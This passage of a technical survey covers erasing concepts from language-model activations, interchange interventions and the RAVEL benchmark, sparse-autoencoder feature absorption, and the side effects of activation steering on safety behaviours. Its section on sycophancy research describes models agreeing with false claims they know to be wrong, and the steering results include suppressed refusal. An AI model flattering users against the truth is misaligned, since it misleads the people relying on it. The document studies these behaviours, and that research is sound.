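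This limit concerns the amount of information, not its usefulness for a task. An eraser could give female nurses and male surgeons one code, and female surgeons and male nurses the other. The code would preserve the full bit but reveal nothing about either gender or occupation. A developer should therefore test for the specific knowledge they need to keep instead of relying on a general measure of preserved information.

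A simulation by Simai and colleagues shows that the unavoidable loss from erasure can fall mainly on variables that depend on the concept. They created data with three hidden variables and made one increasingly dependent on the concept. After erasure, prediction of the concept stayed close to chance, and the two unrelated variables remained almost fully recoverable. The related variable became less recoverable as its dependence on the concept increased.

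### Erasing concepts in running models

Most of these tests used frozen embeddings, which are saved activations with a separate classifier trained on top. In a running model, later layers process the altered activations and may rebuild the concept from other information. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They started at the first layer and fitted each eraser to activations already altered by the earlier erasers.

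They used this procedure to remove part-of-speech information from seven language models. The table gives the prediction error for three of them in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is a similar eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations within the activations.

| Model | No change | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
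| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than erasing random directions, so the models probably rely heavily on that information. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret, because with SAL all three models did worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies, and Pythia did worse even with LEACE. Losing grammatical information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that predictor. Some of the damage probably occurs because later layers receive activations unlike any in training.

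Part of speech is also a much broader concept than most safety concepts, since every word has one. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts. Simai and colleagues come closer to a safety application by using their autoencoder to shift Qwen2.5-7B's final activations from toxic to non-toxic, which replaces the concept's value instead of erasing it. At a moderate strength, the average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81. At the strongest setting reported, toxicity fell to 0.018, but perplexity doubled to 6.86 and the text strayed further from the prompt's topic.

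Hazardous knowledge is also difficult to erase because a label such as "about pathogens" describes a topic, not the facts within it. For a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes only one direction per layer. That would stop a linear probe from detecting the topic, but the model might still recall how a particular virus infects cells. The facts would also remain in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model could switch the eraser off, so removing the facts permanently requires unlearning.

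## Changing one attribute and checking the others

Erasing a concept can put a model in a state that ordinary text never produces, which may itself cause some of the damage. An *interchange intervention* reduces this problem by replacing the part of an activation thought to carry one attribute with the same part from another input. The researcher then checks whether only that attribute changes.

### Moving Paris to Asia

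Suppose a model knows that Paris is in France and in Europe, and that people there speak French. A researcher thinks that direction u carries the continent, and tests this in four steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", and at "Paris" replace the component along u with Tokyo's.
3. Let the later layers finish. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the direction affects the continent.
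4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the swap left the language alone. If it is "Japanese", the direction carries language too.

The replacement itself is:

x′ = x(Paris) − (u·x(Paris))u + (u·x(Tokyo))u

The first two terms are the usual deletion of u, and the third adds Tokyo's value. If the language direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u, and Tokyo's value along u is 2 higher than Paris's, the swap also raises the language reading by 1.2. The later layers determine whether that is enough to turn "French" into "Japanese", so the researcher checks the model's answers. The combination of Tokyo's continent with everything else about Paris may be new to the model, even though each part comes from real text.

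### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from this test. It covers five types of entity:

| Type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
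| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

The researchers tested Llama2-7B on 2,800 entities whose attributes it knew well. They held back either some of the entities or some of the prompt wordings, to check that a feature also works on new cases. Each feature receives three scores:

Cause = share of swaps that give the target attribute the other entity's value

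Isolate = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) ÷ 2

A swap that does nothing has a Cause score of 0% and an Isolate score near 100%, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. A feature therefore has to score well above 50% to show real separation.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features. Principal components and sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and a classifier then picks the ones that predict the attribute. An adversarial probe searches for a subspace to erase, like the linear erasers described earlier. *Binary masking* selects neurons and *distributed alignment search* learns a subspace, and both train directly on swaps that should change the target attribute. Their multi-task versions also train to keep the other attributes unchanged.

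| Method | Disentangle score, new entities | Disentangle score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Binary masking | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task binary masking | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

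Learned subspaces did better than selected neurons under the same kind of training, which suggests that the model spreads these attributes across neurons. The sparse autoencoder did about as well as doing nothing. For a city's language, its features had an Isolate score of 92% on new entities but a Cause score of 5%. A developer who checked only for side effects would rate these features highly, even though swapping them almost never changed the language.

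Training a method both to change the target attribute and to leave the others alone involves a trade-off. For a city's country, ordinary alignment search changed the target in 84% of swaps and left the other attributes alone in 30%. The multi-task version changed the target in 66% and left the others alone in 83%. For verbs, it left the others alone in 90% of swaps on new entities by changing the target in only 9%. Reporting the two scores separately is therefore more informative than averaging them.

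### Attributes that belong together

Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods. Someone who learns that a city is in Japan will also expect its people to speak Japanese. A model that makes this inference gets a lower isolation score, even though the inference is sensible. Continent and time zone also tended to change with other attributes, partly because many time zone names begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

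Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, although Huang and colleagues chose them as a pair that is only weakly correlated in the real world. Both are numbers that describe a location, so the model may represent them in similar ways. Language and continent, by contrast, could be separated. Separation also improved with depth. For a city's country, the Isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

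A developer could build a similar test for viruses, with attributes such as family, host, route of transmission and vaccine. A virus's family predicts much about its other attributes, as a city's country predicts its language. If swapping the family also changed the host, the developer would need to determine whether the model had inferred the new host from the new family or the feature encoded both attributes.

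A low score can also mean that the researcher has the wrong idea of how the model works. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran swaps on multiple-choice science questions to separate the position of the right answer from the letter that labels it. In Gemma-2-2B, alignment search produced the expected answer in 76% of swaps for position and 88% for the letter, averaged over layers. Selected neurons reached 63% and 82%, and selected sparse autoencoder features only 54% and 70%. But when they looked for a "carry the one" variable in addition problems, alignment search and feature selection scored between 31% and 33% in that model, which may not add numbers that way.

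A poor result with one method doesn't prove that two attributes are inseparable, because a better method may still separate them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods on the *MIB* tests. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes an unsupervised method that represents each activation by the region of the space it falls in. Using only the region centres, the method scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. Attributes like these may therefore depend on where an activation lies as well as on single directions.

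### SAEBench's separation scores

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted RAVEL to compare more than 200 sparse autoencoders. It chose features by training on swaps, whereas Huang and colleagues had used a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a Disentangle score of 0.71 for one autoencoder on this version of RAVEL. The better choice of features probably explains some of the improvement over the earlier scores, but the language model and the mix of entities also differ.

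SAEBench also includes two tests that set features to zero. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is stricter than a swap, because changing a few features can alter an answer even when many others also carry the concept. Setting features to zero removes the concept only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The researcher removes the features most associated with gender, then tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations:

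score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5.

*Targeted probe perturbation* uses several classes, such as accountants, dentists and filmmakers, with one probe for each. The researcher removes the features for one class and measures how much accuracy each probe loses:

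score = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

If removing the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 on average, the score is 0.25. Both tests measure the effect on a classifier, so they don't show what the language model itself would output after the removal.

Most types of autoencoder became worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, so broad concepts can keep their own features.

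Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later found serious problems with the two removal scores. When Chanin removed 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would make an untrained one look better. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal gave better autoencoders lower scores when it removed many features. The RAVEL score was much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five repeats. But Chanin could not check it against known features, because it needs a real language model, so its stability doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

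### Feature splitting and absorption

A sparse autoencoder can also make a concept look less entangled than it is. In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with an uppercase "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds both features. Chanin and colleagues detect a split by adding features to a sparse probe one at a time and looking for a jump in its accuracy.

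*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. One feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine with a probe for the letter S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Removing the feature no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first took out its S component.

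The penalty that keeps most features inactive encourages the autoencoder to combine concepts that occur together into one feature. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can use the combined feature for that word and lower the penalty without losing accuracy.

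Chanin and colleagues define the *absorption rate* as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of cases a probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because they count a case only when the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates. SAEBench also counts partial absorption. If the main features supply 0.3 of the reading along the probe's direction and absorbing features supply 0.6, the absorption score is 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67.

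A feature that seems to represent pathogens could mislead a developer if it misses some of them. Suppose it fires only on texts about pathogens but misses those about smallpox, which has its own feature. Removing the general feature might do little damage to the model's knowledge of immunology, partly because its knowledge of smallpox stays intact. Removing the smallpox feature as well could damage what the model knows about the history of vaccination. Before trusting a low side-effect score, the developer should check which pathogen texts the feature misses.

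### Disentanglement in image models

Researchers were measuring this kind of separation in image models before RAVEL. An image of a simple object has factors such as the object's shape, size and position, and an ideal model would represent each with its own variable. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three criteria for cases where the true factors are known. They are *disentanglement* (whether each variable represents only one factor), *completeness* (whether each factor is represented by only one variable) and *informativeness* (how well the variables predict the factors).

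To compute disentanglement, a researcher trains a predictor for each factor and records how important each variable is to it. For one variable, the shares of importance across K factors give:

disentanglement = 1 − entropy of the shares, using logarithms to base K

With two factors, a variable that helps predict only one of them scores 1. If its importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between them, it scores 0.53, and if the split is equal, it scores 0. The score depends on which variables are chosen. In the earlier example of two neurons with perpendicular concept directions, each neuron scores 0, although rotating the axes would separate the concepts perfectly. The score is also based on prediction, whereas RAVEL tests the effects of changing the representation.

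The freedom to rotate also limits what a model can learn without labels. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without built-in assumptions about the method and the data. Suppose that two independent, normally distributed factors, a and b, generate a set of images. Now define:

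p = (a + b) ÷ √2

q = (a − b) ÷ √2

The factors p and q are also independent and normally distributed, and they can generate exactly the same images as a and b. A method that sees only the images can't tell which pair is the true one. If it separates a from b, it mixes p with q, because changing a alone changes both p and q. The same problem arises for other distributions with a continuous density, because one can convert each factor to a normal one, rotate the pair and convert back.

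The theorem does not show that disentanglement fails in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours the true factors. The proof also covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result for dependent ones.

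For language models, the theorem limits what researchers can discover without labels. It doesn't imply that a model must entangle pathogens with immunology. The theorem doesn't apply to distributed alignment search, because that method trains on known attributes. Sparse autoencoders don't use labels, but they rely on the assumption that features are usually absent. This assumption can rule out the rotated pair, because when a is present and b is absent, p and q are both nonzero, which makes the original pair sparser. The assumption can also favour the wrong features, as in absorption, where the sparsest description of "short" merges two concepts.

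### Tests on safety concepts

Little work from 2025 and 2026 applies such tests to safety concepts. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in misalignment research, recommends checking that an intervention changes its target more than it changes closely related behaviours. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) measures the overlap between features for safety and features for a text's language, across eight languages and three model families. It also compares rates of harmful responses before and after interventions.

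The closest study to RAVEL, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), uses steering instead of swaps. It separated sycophantic agreement, where a model accepts a false claim despite knowing the right answer, from genuine agreement with a true claim and from exaggerated praise of the user. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2. Steering with each direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour, and the pattern held in two smaller models.

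The main steering test has a weakness because, before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering along a single direction for agreeing more would therefore have increased only sycophantic agreement, and steering against it would have reduced only genuine agreement. Stronger evidence comes from harder conversations without fixed templates, and from steering that still worked after removing the other behaviours' directions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looks for separate subtypes within sycophantic agreement.

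## Side effects of steering

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three closely related behaviours and checked how steering each one affected the other two. A developer who wants a more honest or more cautious model has to check many more behaviours, because the same change could affect the model's politics, its moral judgments or its tendency to flatter users. Siu and colleagues steered a few safety behaviours in small open models and tested the effects on many others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours and measured how each affected 66 others. Both studies measure entanglement in the model's behaviour but don't measure its cause inside the model.

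### The SteeringSafety benchmark

SteeringSafety combines 18 datasets into tests of nine areas, which Siu and colleagues call perspectives.

| Perspective | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Agreeing with toxic statements about groups of people |
| Implicit bias | Relying on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting the text supplied with a question |
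| Extrinsic hallucination | Inventing facts when answering from memory |
| Social behaviours | Flattery, favouring brands, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-text questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Believing common misconceptions, changing a user's meaning when rephrasing |
| Normative judgment | Everyday moral dilemmas, political opinions |

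The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on one perspective at a time and ran all the tests again. They compared five steering methods, which differ in how they find a direction and in whether they delete it or add a multiple of it. If y is a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the two main measures are:

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) ÷ (1 − y) over the target's datasets

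entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets]

Effectiveness divides each gain by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Entanglement has no such adjustment, so it stays in the units of the test scores.

Suppose steering raises a model's score on a hallucination test from 0.60 to 0.70. The steering's effectiveness is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. On three other tests, the score falls by 0.08 for flattery, rises by 0.06 for morality and stays the same for reasoning. The entanglement is √[(0.0064 + 0.0036 + 0) ÷ 3] = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points. A fall of 0.10 on one test and no change on the other two would give the same result, so the developer also needs the individual scores.

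Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, which gives a ratio of 4.3 in this example. An intervention that does very little can still have a high ratio. For example, one method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, although no method closed as much as 20% of the gap to a perfect bias score.

### Which behaviours shift most

Social behaviours and normative judgment shifted most, by more than 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning shifted by less than 2 points in every case. The table below gives the averages for steering against hallucination and against bias. The harmful share is the part of the squared change that came from worsening scores. These figures leave out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

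| Area tested | Change when steering hallucination (points) | Harmful share | Change when steering bias (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative judgment (morality only) | 6.9 | 90% | 3.4 | 93% |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | – | – |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 | 52% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |
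| Refusal | 0.8 | 70% | 0.7 | 87% |

Over the whole benchmark, harmful changes account for 84.3% of the measured entanglement, but only 515 of the 990 changes made a score worse, while 343 made it better and 132 left it unchanged. Steering that suppressed refusal had the largest side effects and dominates the total, but the harmful share is still about 78% for hallucination and bias steering alone. Part of the imbalance may come from the starting scores, since a model that scores 0.9 can fall by 0.9 but rise by only 0.1.

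The small effect on reasoning is partly due to the tests. Llama answered 26.1% of the long-text questions correctly before steering. These questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and Llama showed almost no ability on them that steering could reduce.

The political results differ most between models. The test asks a model to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, and the shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. Under the standard settings, 67% of Llama's responses to the political questions contained no valid answer, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The shifts therefore reflect a preference that a user might never see in the model's text.

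A side effect found in one model may not appear in another, or may have the opposite sign. Results were more consistent within the Qwen family, where the ranking of methods by their ratios was similar in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A small model may therefore help developers choose a method for a larger one in the same family.

Squaring the changes also makes noise count as entanglement, because random rises and falls no longer cancel. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so five extra bad answers lower its score by 4.5 points. Five more wrong answers on the expert-level reasoning test, which has 448 questions, would lower that score by 1.1 points. Some of the gap between social behaviours and reasoning could come from this difference in test size. The social scores also depend on a judge model, GPT-4o, whose agreement with people averages 0.71 on a scale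 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues built their measurement around noise control. Their list of 67 behaviours includes asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. They measured the effects in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

1. For each behaviour, compute a steering direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it.
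2. Steer with a direction only if it reliably changes its own behaviour. This left 52 behaviours to steer in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. All 67 remained as possible side effects.
3. Generate answers to 96 prompts about subjects such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. Use five steering strengths, within the range where the text stays fluent, and generate four answers at each strength.
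4. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. The average slope over the prompts is one entry in the matrix.

Suppose a model scores 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 for initiative at steering strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope is 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a total change of 0.4 points. The researchers report this total because the slope alone is uninformative when the model can tolerate a direction only at tiny strengths.

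To decide whether an average slope is real, they divide it by its standard error:

t = average slope ÷ (standard deviation of the slopes ÷ √96)

If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 49, the standard error is 5 and t is 2, which is normally just enough to count as significant. But each Gemma matrix has 3,432 entries to test, so about 170 would pass an ordinary 5% test even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects to 5%.

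Between 33% and 50% of the tested entries showed a significant change, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the design could usually detect changes as small as 0.10 to 0.12. In a small control, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, while steering for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

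The scores are less certain than these controls suggest, because they all come from a model judge. A model from another family ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But one person who rated 15 of the behaviours agreed well with the judge (a correlation of 0.70 or more) on only four, including empathy and detection of harmful intent.

### One pattern behind many side effects

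A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. This pattern is a table in which every entry is a product of two numbers:

effect of A on B ≈ (how much A makes the model elaborate) × (how strongly B responds to elaboration)

Steering for initiative makes answers more elaborate, with more examples and more step-by-step explanation. Steering for minimal answers does the reverse. In Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90.

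Ong and colleagues checked whether the pattern came from the judge giving the same answers high scores on many behaviours. In text from unsteered models, the largest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in the scores. Answer length doesn't explain most of the original pattern either, since a model based only on length accounted for 11 to 19% of the variance in the matrix.

Many of these side effects are unsurprising, and a developer may not mind them. A model that volunteers more advice will also give more examples. But about half of the significant effects were mostly independent of the pattern. For the four core safety behaviours, such as strictness in refusing, the pattern accounted for 41 to 43% of the squared effects in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen. A developer who ruled out a change in elaboration could therefore still miss much of steering's effect on safety.

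### When two behaviours affect each other in opposite ways

In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs, depending on the model. There were 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. When both effects in a pair had to pass a test together, all 39 pairs passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

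Effects with opposite signs are even harder to forecast from cosine and other symmetric measures than the one-way effects that Sharma and colleagues found between kinds of refusal. A symmetric measure has the same value in both directions, so any forecast based on it alone must also be the same in both directions. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.2, the forecast with the smallest squared error is 0.05, which has the wrong sign for the second effect. Any negative forecast would have the wrong sign for the first.

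This explains only part of why cosine does badly, because most mutually coupled pairs have matching signs. Ong and colleagues fitted a line from cosine to effect size and tested it on behaviours left out of the fit. The ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Whitening the activations first raised the Gemma figures to 21% and 23% but lowered the one for Qwen. A developer would therefore have to measure the side effects to find out which version predicts them better.

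In these three models, steering vectors with a higher cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction did not tend to have larger effects on refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and their uncertainty ranges exclude a moderate positive relationship. Some developers treat a low cosine as a sign that a new steering vector is safe, but this check is only useful if such a relationship exists.

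### Forecasting a side effect without steering

Ong and colleagues replace the cosine with a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs three things:

- the steering direction v for behaviour A, at the layer where the developer adds it
- a probe r for behaviour B, which reads that behaviour from activations four to five layers later
- a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one

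The researchers fit the probe and the matrix on about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers per model. Measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers per model. The forecast is:

effect of A on B ≈ r · (Wv)

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the honesty direction is (1, 0) and the caution direction is (0, 1). The probe for each behaviour points the same way as that behaviour's direction. The layers between the steering and the probes turn (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.3, 0.9). Steering for honesty then raises the caution reading by 0.5, and steering for caution lowers the honesty reading by 0.3. The cosine between the two directions is 0, so a developer who relied on it would expect no side effect in either case.

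To test the forecast, the researchers held out one behaviour at a time and predicted its effects on the others. They included only target behaviours that the probes could read well, which left 37 to 46 of the 67. The forecast's ranking of a new steering direction's effects had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking. Ordinary cosine reached 0.14 to 0.28, and measurement noise caps any method at 0.83 to 0.91.

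For the 10% of effects that it predicted to be largest, the forecast gave the right sign in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. This is better than always guessing the more common sign, which would have been right in 50 to 58% of cases. Cosine gave the right sign in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top 10%, and the forecast's lead over it is too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast covers more behaviours, though, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour and not a direction that reliably steers it, which some behaviours lack.

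The forecast is also poor at finding the largest side effects. When it was used to pick five behaviours for a developer to check, 25% to 34% of them were among the most strongly affected. Picking the five that had changed most under other steering directions raised this to 42% to 54%. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. Some behaviours apparently change a lot whichever behaviour the developer steers. A developer who has already tested a few steering directions could use those results to decide which behaviours to check, and use the forecast to guess whether each will rise or fall.

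### Is superposition the cause?

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition could produce the side effects in SteeringSafety, and that the results could vary because each model packs features differently. Testing this would require identifying the packed features behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering direction acts on them.

The matrix of 67 behaviours is hard to explain by overlapping directions alone. Within one layer, steering along either of two overlapping directions shifts the reading on the other in proportion to the same cosine, so both effects have the same sign. Opposite signs require another mechanism, such as later layers that process the two directions differently. Superposition, which packs unrelated features together, should also scatter side effects across unrelated behaviours. But the largest pattern links behaviours that all involve how much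 the model says, which looks more like the structural overlap between related concepts that Ivanov and colleagues describe. Superposition could still contribute to the remaining effects, but neither study isolates its contribution.

### Steering values and social bias

Social bias was an early test case for steering with single features. Esin Durmus, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating feature steering*. Later work has examined whether an improved bias score means the model has become less biased.

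Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against stereotypes in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025). Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text. In fine-tuned models, which have had further training, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. An aggregate score can hide this difference, as the invented percentages below illustrate.

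| Kind of answer | Before steering | Intended change | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Unrelated | 20% | 20% | 10% |

A score that counts only anti-stereotypical answers rises from 30% to 40% in both cases, but the model gives fewer stereotypical answers in only one of them. The developer would have to report the rates of all three kinds of answer to see this difference.

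Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning squeezes activations into a narrower cone, so that a direction for bias overlaps with directions for unrelated behaviours. If they are right, this is a problem for developers, because almost every model that people talk to has been fine-tuned. All the models in SteeringSafety were fine-tuned too, and steering them against bias also changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

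Moral judgment is closer to what people usually mean by values. Siu and colleagues steered their three models towards the morally correct answer in short dilemmas. Scores barely changed in Qwen, rose moderately in Gemma and rose by up to 21.2% in Llama. Two of the steering methods also made Llama less likely to contradict a supplied text, but they increased its explicit and implicit bias and made it invent more facts.

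For some concepts, the side effects follow similarities that people would recognise. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate short stories after every sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings.

The researchers then placed the six emotions on a two-dimensional map, using only the unsteered model's ratings. Emotions that were closer together on the map affected each other more. The correlation between distance and side effect was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story genres, or about 42% and 18% of the variance. The emotions also formed two groups, with happiness and surprise in one and the remaining four in the other. Steering an emotion had no average effect on the other group.

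These results look more encouraging than those of Ong and colleagues, who found that similarity explained little. Bigelow and colleagues measure similarity by comparing a model's ratings, while Ong and colleagues compare steering directions. Six emotions are also a much narrower set than 67 behaviours. Bigelow and colleagues found weaker effects on the target and stronger side effects in a third set of concepts, chosen to have no common structure. Distance on a map is symmetric, like a cosine, so it would fail on the same pairs of opposite effects.

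As with a city's country and language, it's debatable whether lower happiness ratings count as a side effect, since a sadder story is usually less happy. A developer has to decide which consequences are part of the intended change before counting the rest as damage.

### Choosing the concept and the strength

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 assistant behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the direction clearly separated activations with the behaviour from activations without it, and when the individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. A developer can check both before steering. If a direction separates the examples badly, increasing the steering strength is a poor remedy because strong steering can make the generated text worse.

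A common safeguard is a distribution filter. The developer runs ordinary, harmless instructions through the model with and without steering and compares the probabilities of the next token. The difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

divergence = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + …

Each p is a token's probability without steering and each q is its probability with steering. Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength whose average divergence is above 0.1. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 70% and 30% to 50% each, the divergence is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.08, so even this visible change is below the cutoff.

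When the researchers removed the filter, steering against hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter clearly prevents some damage, but not all of it, since every figure in the earlier table comes from steering that had passed the filter. An average over ordinary instructions may barely change when steering affects only how a model answers moral or political questions.

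*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives the divergence at several strengths for a model with 1.5 billion weights, alongside the divergence for random directions.

| Steering strength | Chosen direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

Random directions cause more than half as much divergence as the chosen one, so the filter largely measures steering strength. Divergence also grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts divergence by three-quarters but movement along an overlapping concept by only half. A vector can therefore pass the filter easily and still have a noticeable side effect. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports no significant change on two benchmarks of knowledge and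 reasoning at a strength of 20 (42.3% to 40.0% and 75.4% to 75.2%), but those benchmarks would not detect a change in values.

### Steering only some prompts

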